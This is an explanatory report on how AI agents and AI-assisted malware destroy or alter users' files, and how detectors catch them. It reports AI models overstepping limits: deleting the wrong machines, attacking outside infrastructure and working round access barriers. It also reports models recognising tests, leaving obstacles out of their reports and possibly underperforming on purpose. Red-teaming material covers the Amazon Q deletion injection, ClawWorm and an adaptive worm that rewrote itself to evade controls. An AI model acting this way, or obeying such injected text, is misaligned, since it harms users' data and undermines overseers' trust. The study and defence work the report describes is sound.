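In July 2025, an outsider tried to make Amazon Q, a coding assistant, destroy its users' data. The assistant's extension for a popular code editor had nearly a million installations. The outsider added an instruction to the extension's public source code, written in plain English, for an AI agent to delete the user's files and their data in Amazon's cloud. Amazon included the change in an official release.

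In its security bulletin, Amazon attributed the incident to an access token with excessive permissions. It said an error had stopped the added code from running, so no customer's data had changed. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that they had deliberately made the instruction defective to expose Amazon's weak security. Under either explanation, users were protected by a flaw in the attack rather than by any safeguard on their computers. Security researchers noticed the change and reported it, and Amazon withdrew the release and issued a clean one.

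The harmful part was a short English text, which an attacker could reword in many ways to avoid matching a signature. Limiting what the agent could delete would have reduced the damage regardless of the wording, but the limit would have had to cover the cloud account as well as the laptop.

An AI system can also attack computers that its maker never meant it to touch. In 2026, OpenAI models attacked outside infrastructure during testing, in an incident involving Hugging Face. A company under such an attack can't easily tell from its own records whether the intruding AI belongs to a criminal or a laboratory, and has to shut it out either way. The difference matters more afterwards, because a laboratory can stop its models and hand over a record of what they did, which a criminal is unlikely to do. The risk to outsiders is a reason to confine models during testing as well as after release.

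Even so, people remain behind many AI-assisted attacks, as Gizmodo pointed out in its coverage of Google's September findings.

### Familiar attacks at a higher speed

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Newsweek reported that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

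The individual cases mostly support the NCSC's view. The June ransomware attack exploited years-old flaws and an administrator's account that its owner had left open to the internet. Clark, who had good reason to stress what was new, conceded that none of the techniques was novel or sophisticated. VOLTA can do all its stealing without a model, and PROMPTSTEAL used ordinary commands to copy files.

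Programs that adapt arguably also change the defender's task. If a model writes new commands on each machine, a rule based on one sample may not match the next attack. Blocking one step is less effective when the agent can diagnose the failure and try another way within a minute. When malware uses the victim's own AI tools, as QUIETVAULT does, its search for secrets may look like normal activity. SiliconANGLE reports that some attackers have begun to put text in their malware that seems intended to make AI-based scanners refuse to examine it.

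The two views differ more about response than about prevention. Updating software, closing unused accounts and keeping a backup that the computer can't overwrite all work however fast the attack is, because they are in place before it starts. A plan that relies on a person reading an alarm and deciding what to do is much weaker against an attack that takes minutes. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". Most home users have no one watching for alarms, so they have always depended on automatic protection and backups. For them, cheaper attacks add more to the danger than faster ones, because they make it worthwhile to attack more people.

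Using a model also exposes attackers in new ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that an Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used the information to disrupt the group's campaign. The makers of commercial models can look for suspicious requests and close accounts, but only when attackers use a company's service. SiliconANGLE reports that one group with suspected links to China appears to have run open models on cloud computers it had broken into, where no AI company could see its requests.

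### What field reports miss

Careful attackers leave little evidence for analysts to find, and a program like VOLTA deletes itself. Talos's analysis of a sample shows what the malware can do, but not how many people it has stolen from.

Analysts also have to infer that a model was involved, often from traces that an attacker could have removed. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals had used AI to develop one attack, partly because the code contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. Comments in CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, described parts of the code as unused filler. If an attacker deletes such comments, analysts may not notice that AI was used, so the reports probably undercount its use. The reports can also exaggerate AI's importance, because code written with a model's help does not necessarily use a model when it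 runs.

The companies that publish these findings usually sell protection against the threats they describe. Sysdig sells software that watches for suspicious behaviour on running servers, and its report on the June attack recommends that kind of monitoring. Being the first to document a new type of attack also brings publicity. These incentives are a reason to treat words such as "first" and "autonomous" with care, but not to dismiss the evidence. Clark published commands and exact times that other specialists can examine, and Google Threat Intelligence Group labelled PROMPTFLUX experimental. The NCSC has no product to sell, which gives its calmer assessment extra weight, although it too can only judge the attacks it has seen.

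Most of the victims in these reports are organisations, which have logs and can pay investigators. A family whose laptop has been encrypted is more likely to take it to a repair shop or buy a new one. Unless someone saves a copy of the malware and sends it to a security company, nobody will find out whether a model was involved.

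## Laboratory tests of destructive and self-spreading AI

Unlike users' complaints, laboratory tests also record runs in which nothing goes wrong. But testers usually choose hard tasks, so an owner shouldn't expect the same failure rate at home.

### Overwriting a user's changes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, includes a test of accidental overwriting. The agent gets a difficult task, and the testers deliberately place a user's changes and data where the agent could overwrite them. Something similar happens at home when an agent reorganises a folder while its owner is editing a letter in it. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

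| Model | Left the user's data alone | Left the data alone and completed the task |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol is the most capable GPT-5.6 model, and Luna is the cheapest. If the scores are shares of tasks, Sol overwrote something in 17% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 12%. The last column matters because an agent that never touched a file would get a perfect score for leaving data alone. It counts the tasks in which the agent left the data alone and also did the job correctly, and Sol and GPT-5.5 tie at 44%. In another 39% of tasks, Sol left the data alone but got the job wrong.

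Sol's lower avoidance score doesn't necessarily mean it has worse judgement. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. If GPT-5.5 still had those instructions in this comparison, they may explain part of the gap.

The test also covers only one kind of accident. A model can be careful about other people's edits and still delete the wrong thing, as GPT-5.6 did when it wiped users' home folders that summer. In a simulation of work inside OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

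### Destructive outcomes in office work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a broader test in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging, web browsing and project management. The testers wrote ambiguous instructions and included files or accounts that were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely. They ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

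| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy brought Sol's rate of destructive actions down to zero, as did the change of model. Sol's rate for unauthorised transactions is higher than its rate for all outcomes combined, so OpenAI must have calculated the rate for each category over a different set of runs.

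The July and September tests measure different things, so their results don't show that destructive errors fell from 17% to zero. Sol took both and failed 17% of the time in the July test and 2.9% in the September test. The July test puts someone's data in the agent's way and counts how often the agent overwrites it. The September test sets many kinds of trap, and an agent can fail without destroying any data, for example by sending an email or buying something.

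How much a zero shows also depends on the number of runs. When an event doesn't occur in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the usual 95% limit). Three hundred clean runs are compatible with a rate of 1%, and it takes about 3,000 to lower the limit to 0.1%. At 0.1%, someone who gave an agent twenty such tasks a day would have a destructive error about every fifty days. In the table, for example, Astra caused no service disruptions without the policy but some with it. That difference is probably chance, because asking for approval is unlikely to have made Astra more disruptive.

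Astra also scored zero in related tests, but OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. In another test, Astra looked for a way around barriers such as "access denied" messages in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that GPT-6 Astra could have passed many of the published tests while only pretending to share its makers' aims. The news site Transformer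 quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model covertly and deliberately did badly on a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

These doubts matter most for deliberate misconduct. Knowing it is being tested doesn't stop a model from misreading a folder's address, though it might make the model check more often. The 0.0% result for destructive actions is therefore better evidence about Astra's competence than about what it would do if deleting something helped it achieve a goal.

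Comparisons between companies are weaker still. OpenAI's product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that on an internal benchmark Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By the same figures, Fable 5.1 produced fewer than half as many as Sol. The benchmark combines deletions with leaks of confidential information and other mishaps, so the models could differ in deletions in ways the percentages don't show. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos a rate of 0.3% on a test of destructive actions. That test counts attempts, while OpenAI's workplace test counts outcomes, so comparing the 0.3% with OpenAI's 0.0% doesn't show which model is safer with files.

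### Documents that change unnoticed

Silent alteration is harder to measure than deletion because someone has to know what the document should contain. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, the Microsoft Research study of long editing chains, gets round this by asking for edits that a second instruction can reverse:

1. A model receives a real document, such as a charity's accounts, and splits it into separate files by type of expense.
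2. In a fresh session, the model merges the files back into one document in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original.

A perfect model would return the original content every time, so the researchers didn't need to write model answers. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, each starting from the previous result. The program compares meaning instead of wording. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. The scores for the three best models, out of 100, were:

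| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Short trials are a poor guide to long ones. After two edits, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91, but GPT 5 finished at 48 and Kimi K2.5 at 64. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models preserved the documents almost perfectly. Even Gemini did so in just 11 fields. Models did worse on ordinary prose and on specialised formats such as musical notation.

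Four OpenAI models scored another 6 points lower on average when they had tools for reading and writing files and running code. Such tools can let an agent change one line without rewriting the whole document, but these models mostly wrote whole files anyway. The harness was basic, so a commercial agent might do better.

The simulated user never looks at the document, whereas a real one would probably notice that half the accounts were missing. People also rarely ask for an edit and then its exact reverse. After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft clarified its claims in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the method as a controlled evaluation. The 25% average loss for the three best models is therefore a poor estimate of the damage to a typical letter. The compounding is more likely to carry over to real use, because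 any unnoticed error becomes part of the next version. An owner can limit it by keeping the original and, where possible, starting each new edit from that.

These alterations need not be deliberate. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated deployments in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program's code. The researchers sought situations in which an agent's failure could do harm, so the cases show that such conduct is possible but not how often it occurs.

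### A prototype mistaken for a criminal's work

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known ransomware powered by AI, which it named PromptLock. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files and security companies look for new threats. PromptLock contained prompts for an open model from OpenAI, which generated short programs that searched the victim's files, copied some of them off the device and encrypted them. ESET said that a function for destroying data seemed unfinished and that the program looked like a proof of concept or work in progress.

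Researchers at New York University's engineering school then recognised the code as their own. They had built it to study whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. Nothing in the file identified it as academic work. ESET's mistake is understandable because the code did what ransomware does, and analysts can't tell from a sample alone who made it or whether anyone has been attacked with it.

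The university's team tested the prototype on simulated personal computers, company servers and industrial controllers. A complete attack cost about 70 cents with a commercial model, and running an open model on the attacker's own hardware would avoid that charge. Because the model writes new programs for each run, they differ each time. The team said the prototype wouldn't work outside its laboratory. The tests are therefore evidence that such an attack is feasible, but they give little indication of how many files a criminal could encrypt before being stopped.

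### A worm that works out its own attacks

Unlike a worm, PromptLock doesn't spread. A classic worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to look for a way into each new machine. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built it to find out whether small models that anyone can download could do this.

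They released it from one machine into an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, 15 separate times, and left it alone for seven days each time. These are the averages per run:

| Stage | Machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained an administrator's control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 61.8% |

Guan and colleagues give the second figure as 73.8% of the network, but that is the share of the machines on which the worm had found the flaw.

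Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The rest failed mostly because the model wrote faulty code for a sensible plan. Repeated attacks made up for these failures, since once the worm had copied itself, several copies could attack a difficult machine in turn, and each might try a different approach. In some runs, the chain of copies reached seven generations.

The researchers also included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm received published information about the flaws during the experiment and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners therefore can't assume they are safe from a model because its training ended before a flaw was published. Updates still protect against the worm, but they have to arrive sooner.

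#### The computing power it needed

The model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is ordinary in a data centre but far more than most laptops have. Not every infected device needs such a processor, because a copy of the worm on a small device can send its queries to a copy on a bigger machine. Even a camera can therefore serve as a base for further attacks. Because the model runs on stolen hardware, no AI company can cut it off by closing an account.

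The main experiment made this part easier than it would be in practice, because a shared pool of processors handled all the worm's queries. Guan and colleagues used this setup because they had 30 graphics processors and wanted to run several copies of the network at once. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in installing the model on a captured machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that the worm might spread more slowly if an attacker started with a single suitable machine.

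Even with this help, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, about 17 machines. WannaCry, a conventional worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. The AI worm is slow because it queries its model hundreds of times for each target. Faster hardware and better models will shorten the time it needs, but for now a defender would have days to react.

#### What kept it in the laboratory

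On several occasions the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself had failed, and in some cases it did so to get round security controls on the machine. The team had not instructed it to improve itself. Any barrier inside a virtual machine was therefore open to tampering, so the researchers put the barriers in the software and servers that ran the virtual machines:

- A filter blocked all traffic leaving a virtual machine unless a rule allowed it.
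- A local store of downloads stood in for the internet, so the worm could install what it needed without going online.
- Further controls blocked the laboratory's own servers from passing anything out.
- A cryptographic check stopped the worm from starting by accident anywhere else.

Other programs monitored these barriers and restored them if something disturbed them. The researchers confirmed each infection by examining the machine directly instead of trusting the worm's own logs. According to Guan and colleagues' project page, the worm has never run outside this environment. The team has not released the code.

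The experiment measured how the worm spread, and the worm wasn't designed to delete or encrypt files. WannaCry and NotPetya, both released in 2017, show how much damage a worm can do when its author designs it to do so.

### Instructions that spread between agents

A worm can also consist of text that spreads by prompt injection. In OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to run this test, so GPT-6 Astra had already been trained against similar attacks.

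An outside company, Gray Swan, supplied a more independent test with 1,810 selected attacks, whose aims included data destruction, theft and unauthorised payments. An attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Repeated attempts are realistic because planting text takes little effort and many agents may read the same page. Even at the lower 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's own test, about 21 of every 10,000 agents that met such an attack would follow it.

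A worm also needs the agent to pass the instructions on. In RAGworm, a 2025 experiment mentioned by Guan and colleagues, a piece of text spread between AI email assistants. An assistant that read the text included it in messages it sent, where other assistants could read it. ClawWorm, a laboratory attack from 2026, did this with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. A single message could get an agent to save the attacker's instructions in its own settings, where they survived a restart, and to send them to other agents it met. ClawWorm resembles a classic virus more than most AI software does, because its text attaches itself to a host, stays there and copies itself. But it spreads through the agent's normal ability to read and write messages, so an operating system patch wouldn't stop it.

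The agent's model makes a large difference. OpenAI set up a simulated message board with posts urging any visiting agent to reveal private information or approve improper access. Nobody had asked the agents to talk to one another. Sol joined the discussion in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra joined in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is close to a worst case for Sol. The zero for Astra has the limits already described. The test also didn't cover agents that work together for the same user, which probably have more reason to trust each other's messages. A text worm could exploit that trust.

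### From test networks to laptops and phones

All 33 machines on the Toronto network had at least one flaw that the researchers had planted, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. They were therefore unlike a home laptop that installs its updates and runs its built-in scanner. The worm's 61.8% success rate was measured against machines that were all open to attack. On an ordinary network, it would first have to find the vulnerable machines among many that were not.

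The machines ran versions of Linux and Windows Server. None ran macOS, a home edition of Windows, Android or iOS. The worm was worse at gaining full control of Windows machines than Linux ones. This was partly because it had to use text commands on Windows, and the model had probably learned more about Windows from descriptions of menus and buttons.

Guan and colleagues describe their network as a worst case because every machine could reach every other. Many homes are arranged the same way, with laptops, a television and a camera on one Wi-Fi network. But a home has only a few devices, and its router usually blocks unrequested connections from outside, so a worm coming from the internet would have to get past each household's router. It could enter more easily on a laptop that moves between home and an infected office.

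Guan and colleagues nevertheless expect the danger to reach consumers. They argue that cheap, automatic attacks make every connected machine a possible target, even if only as a base for attacking others, and that consumer devices are becoming able to run such models. Both points are plausible, but the experiment tested neither.

The agent tests apply more readily to personal devices, because the same model can run in an office and on a personal laptop, though it may have different permissions on the laptop. OpenAI's result of zero for Sol depends on the confirmation policy, and a home user who lets a coding agent run any command loses much of that protection. The editing study used text documents of a few pages, including everyday ones such as recipes, so it is more relevant to a family's letters than to its photographs.

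Phones are the largest gap in the laboratory tests. A worm that had taken over one app would need another flaw to escape that app's sandbox. Text that spreads between agents wouldn't need one if the user had already given an agent access to messages and photos. The text could then make the agent do anything that access allows, including deleting the photos.

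## How well detectors catch programs that destroy or alter files

The machines in the Toronto worm experiment had no antivirus software. Most home computers have it, because Windows and macOS both come with a malware scanner. Scanners still look for known code, which doesn't help against a new program or an agent the owner installed on purpose, so many security products also watch what programs do to files. This works well against ransomware, which has to damage a lot of files before anyone will pay, but much less well against software that deletes or changes only a few.

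### How a detector scores file activity

A behavioural detector keeps a running score for each program. The score rises when the program treats the owner's files the way ransomware would, and the detector pauses or stops the program once the score passes a threshold.

The simplest sign of a destructive program is how quickly it changes files. Ransomware reads, rewrites, renames or deletes hundreds of files in a short time, while a word processor usually changes only the document its user has open.

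Encryption also scrambles the bytes that identify most file types, such as Word documents and JPEG photos. A detector can also compare the old and new versions of a file with a similarity hash, which measures how alike two files are. An encrypted letter looks like random data, so it no longer resembles the previous draft as it would if someone had only added a paragraph.

Detectors usually measure randomness as Shannon entropy. A byte can have 256 values, and if pᵢ is the share of a file's bytes that have value i, the entropy is

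H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. Encrypted data comes close to 8. *UNVEIL* (Kharraz, Arshad and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the ransomware CryptoWall read part of a drawing with an entropy of 5.21 and wrote back data with an entropy of 7.04. Encryption is harder to detect in JPEG photos because they are already compressed, so their entropy starts close to 8 and rises only slightly.

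Some detectors also plant decoy files, called canaries, among the real ones. The owner has no reason to change a decoy, so any change to one is a clear sign of ransomware (*Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware*, 2025).

Suppose a simple detector gives a program one point for each personal file it overwrites or deletes, three more if the file loses its structure and two more if the new data is much more random. Touching a decoy adds 50 points. The detector raises an alarm if a program reaches 100 points within a minute. (The numbers are invented, but real detectors work in a similar way.)

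| What happens within a minute | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware encrypts 200 letters and spreadsheets | 6 per file | Alarm at the 17th file, or at the 9th if one of the first nine is a decoy |
| An agent deletes 150 duplicate photos, as the owner asked | 1 per file | False alarm at the 100th file |
| An agent deletes three documents the owner needed | 3 in total | No alarm |
| An AI editor redraws a face in one photo | 1 | No alarm |

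The harmless clean-up scores fifty times as many points as the harmful deletion of the three documents. Lowering the threshold to three points would catch the harmful deletion, but it would also interrupt anyone who deletes three old letters. Decoys don't help much either, because an agent that picks out three documents has no reason to touch a decoy. An agent clearing out unused files might well delete one, since nobody uses it.

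### Three detectors from 2016

*CryptoLock (and Drop It)*, by Scaife, Carter and colleagues, describes CryptoDrop, which watches the owner's document folders from a driver that sits between programs and the disk. It looks mainly for changes in a file's type, low similarity between the file's old and new versions, and rising entropy. If a program shows all three signs, CryptoDrop raises that program's score and lowers the threshold for stopping it. Once the score reaches the threshold, CryptoDrop pauses the program's access to the disk and lets the owner decide whether it may continue.

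The researchers collected 2,663 suspected ransomware samples, but only 492 attacked any files when run. They tested CryptoDrop against these 492 on a Windows 7 virtual machine holding 5,099 documents. It caught all of them, after a median loss of 10 files and a maximum of 33. One family, CTB-Locker, typically destroyed 29 files because it started with the smallest, and the similarity hash doesn't work on files under 512 bytes. When the researchers removed those files and reran one of the CTB-Locker samples, it destroyed seven.

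The detector was also tested on 30 ordinary Windows programs. It raised an alarm only for the compression program 7-Zip, which packed the whole documents folder into an archive. Some other harmless programs came fairly close to the alarm threshold of 200 points, with Microsoft Excel reaching 150 and the photo program Adobe Lightroom 107.

CryptoDrop gave a suspicion score of zero to ImageMagick, a program for editing pictures in bulk, when it rotated 1,073 photos and saved each one over the original. That score is right for edits the owner ordered. But an AI editor that silently redrew a face in every photo would probably score zero too, because CryptoDrop recognises damage that makes files unreadable, and the altered photos would still be normal JPEG files. Scaife and colleagues acknowledge that even when a program is encrypting files, CryptoDrop can't tell whether the owner wanted it to.

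Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues (2016), in *ShieldFS*, recorded about 1.7 billion file requests during ordinary use of 11 volunteers' PCs over roughly a month, and compared them with the activity of 383 ransomware samples. The ShieldFS detector learned to distinguish the two from features such as how many folders a program lists, what share of the owner's files it reads, writes or renames, and how random its output is. It treats every file as a decoy, because ransomware has to access the files it encrypts.

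ShieldFS checks both a program's recent activity and its longer history. Checking recent activity separately helps it detect malware that takes over a program after hours of normal behavior, when the long clean record could hide the sudden change. ShieldFS also searches the memory of suspicious programs for traces of an encryption key in use. It detected 298 of 305 malware samples (97.7%) that were not used to train it. It copies files before a program changes them, so the owner lost nothing even in the seven cases it missed.

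Its false-alarm results are more convincing than CryptoDrop's because they come from weeks of real use. The researchers trained the detector on ten of the PCs and tested it on the eleventh, repeating this for each PC. It raised no false alarms on nine PCs and wrongly flagged 0.27% and 0.15% of the running programs on the other two. The flagged programs included Windows' file manager, which had gone through an unusually large number of files, and a programming tool that had written 175 files of nearly random data. An AI agent that reorganises a large folder can easily resemble the file manager in this case, and the volunteers had no such agents in 2016.

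UNVEIL examines suspicious programs in a laboratory and doesn't protect a computer in use. For each program, it creates a new imaginary user with realistic documents, folders and dates, so that malware can't easily recognise the test. It then watches for the same pattern of writing or deleting across many files. Kharraz and colleagues ran 148,223 samples through it, and it identified 13,637 as ransomware. Of those, 72% had been missed by every scanner on VirusTotal when first submitted. The researchers checked the results and found no false positives. Their 96.3% detection rate is approximate because nobody could check every sample by hand.

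UNVEIL also looks for ransomware that locks the screen and leaves the files alone. It takes screenshots from outside the virtual machine before and after the program runs, and checks for a large, lasting change and words typical of a ransom demand. Few detectors examine what the user can see, which is what matters with an on-device filter. UNVEIL would miss a filter that covered one photo, because the change would be small and contain no demand for money. But comparing what the screen shows with what it should show could reveal such a filter.

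### Ransomware tests since 2025

Later papers report similar detection results on newer ransomware. *DEFEAT* (2026) links events across several files to work out what a program is doing overall. It reached 99.2% accuracy on 97.8 million file events from 67 families, and detected 93.9% of attacks after the researchers reordered events to mislead it. *SA-DRL* (2026) cites other recent systems with accuracies of 96–99%.

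An accuracy figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, so it doesn't show an owner how often the detector would interrupt harmless work. *SA-DRL* also criticises most such systems for treating the two errors as equally serious during training. For a home user, losing the family photos is far worse than having a harmless program paused for a moment. However, harmful programs are so rare that even a small false-positive rate can make most alarms false.

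*ranDecepter* (2025) reports tests of its detector on 1,134 ransomware samples from 30 families, collected over the previous five years, with no false positives in the laboratory. The detector caught 204 samples when they tried to create files with extensions known from earlier ransomware, and 895 after a sequence of actions that included writing a ransom note. No files were lost in either group. It recognised another 16 only by the high entropy of their output, after an average loss of seven files.

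Most of these detections therefore relied on things an extortionist does to get paid, such as leaving a note or changing file extensions. A wiper doesn't need to do either, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder wouldn't. The results for the last 16 samples are probably a better guide to how well the detector would catch a wiper that writes random data. A wiper that fills files with zeros would lower their entropy, so the detector would have to rely on the rate of change or the loss of structure.

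#### Commercial products

Independent laboratories test the products that people can install. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, attacks each product ten times, five times with ransomware and five times with programs that steal data. In April, *ATP test* (Selinger, 2026) reported on 20 products for Windows 10. The article gives a total of 4 successful attacks out of 200, but its descriptions of the individual products add up to 6. In July, Selinger (2026) reported that 4 of 170 attacks succeeded against 17 products for Windows 11.

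Of the 185 ransomware attacks, 4 (about 2%) encrypted the computer. In both of the July cases, the product detected the ransomware but failed to stop it completely. Both would count as successes in a detection rate, although the owner would have lost the files.

Each product faced only ten attacks, which copied criminals' current methods, such as hiding malware inside harmless-looking packages. None involved a wiper or a misdirected agent. Because every run was an attack, the tests couldn't measure false alarms.

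The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives does measure them. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists harmless programs that 20 products wrongly flagged or blocked in March:

| Product | False alarms |
|---|---:|
| Kaspersky | 2 |
| Microsoft Defender | 3 |
| Bitdefender | 4 |
| Avast, AVG and Norton | 9 each |
| ESET | 16 |
| Malwarebytes | 23 |
| Panda | 54 |

These counts are useful for comparing products, but they aren't rates, and most of the affected programs have few users. The detailed lists also show that the products' false alarms overlap, with 15 of the 20 products flagging the same harmless package, Thinkgrinder. Some products share a detection engine, and AV-Comparatives complains that some makers justify an alarm by pointing out that other products raised it too. An owner who checks a file with a second scanner may therefore learn less than they expect.

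Microsoft Defender, the scanner built into Windows, does well in these tests. It stopped all ten of AV-TEST's attacks in the April report. It was also one of seven products out of 20 to earn the highest award in AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), which lowers a product's award for too many false alarms. A MalwareTips forum user reports in the thread *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* that Defender blocked 99% of 400 threats with no false positives. At that rate, about four threats got through. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) warns that even a 100% score covers only the widespread threats in the test.

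Security products for companies face harder tests, in which a tester works through the stages of a targeted attack. In September, 11 of 14 products passed AV-Comparatives' test of this kind, according to PR Newswire's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

### Telling an agent's normal work from sabotage

Ransomware is usually a program that is new to the computer. An agent that has followed an attacker's hidden instructions is still the same program with the same permissions, and it may change the same files it changes every day. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an operating system's defences can distinguish these malicious changes from the agent's normal ones.

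They concentrated on the files an agent keeps about itself, such as its memory, instructions and settings. An agent has to update some of these as part of its job, but a harmful change can affect everything it does afterwards. The researchers ran a simplified version of OpenClaw on Linux and gave it four kinds of work, including programming and general office tasks. They recorded 55 sessions with a harmful change and 60 ordinary ones, then applied several detectors:

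| Detector | What it looks for | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms in ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AIDE | Files whose hash has changed | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity that matches fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
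| Statistical model for each kind of work | Unusual size or timing of changes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Patterns learned from earlier sessions | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

STIDE caught everything, but it also flagged nearly every ordinary session, so its alarms carried almost no information. AIDE, an integrity checker, raised 32 false alarms, one for each ordinary session in which the agent had changed one of its own files.

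The decision tree could examine only the 23 of 55 harmful sessions that contained a change of measurable size. It caught 15 of those 23, but that is only 27% of all 55. Even its false-alarm rate of 5% would be a nuisance at home. Someone who ran ten agent sessions a day would get a false alarm about every other day with the decision tree and about five a day with AIDE.

In a separate comparison of 21 harmful sessions with 21 matching ordinary ones, the system's records always showed correctly which file had changed and that the agent had changed it, so poor visibility wasn't the problem. The records looked much the same in both groups. A log like this would help an owner establish afterwards that the agent had deleted the photos, but it wouldn't show at the time that the deletion was unwanted.

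Chen and colleagues also tested five controls for blocking changes to the agent's memory file. Three of them blocked all six kinds of change they tried, but also blocked an update the owner had approved. Backups restored the damaged files in every case they tested, provided the agent couldn't reach the backups.

The 60 ordinary sessions came from only 20 tasks, each run three times, so the percentages are rough. Chen and colleagues expect the basic difficulty to be the same on Windows and macOS, but not the exact numbers. They didn't test letters or photographs, but an agent with permission to edit someone's letters presents the same difficulty, because the operating system can't always distinguish a wanted edit from an unwanted one.

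### Traces that AI software leaves

AI software can leave traces that ordinary malware doesn't. A language model small enough for a laptop still takes up several gigabytes. One with 7 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs 3.5 gigabytes. A file that size is hard to hide, and an owner who has never installed an AI program has good reason to investigate it. But many people now have such files because a photo editor or an assistant uses them, or because their new phone or laptop came with a model.

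Running a model also makes the processor work hard, which can drain a battery and start the fans, but games and video editing do the same. A small image classifier may use too little power for anyone to notice, and malware that queries a model on a remote server puts almost no extra load on the device.

Malware of that second kind has to connect to an AI service. On a computer with no AI tools, a connection from an unknown program to such a service is a strong clue, and it could have exposed PROMPTSTEAL, the spying program that queried a model on Hugging Face. If the owner uses AI assistants often, one more connection won't stand out. A network monitor can identify the service a program contacted, but encryption normally hides what the program sent.

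A program that queries a model usually contains prompts, and often an access key for the service. Analysts can learn a program's purpose more quickly from a prompt in plain English than from its code, and the service can cancel the key to cut off the program's access to the model. But harmless AI apps also contain prompts, and sometimes keys that careless programmers left in.

A detector can combine these clues, for example by looking for a program that contacts an AI service and then immediately changes files it has never touched before. Coding agents routinely do this, though it would be unusual for a calculator, so the clues are evidence that software uses AI but not that it does harm. A detector that relies on them will also miss malware that a model helped to write but that contains no AI, such as the encryption program ENCFORGE.

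### What the AI company can see

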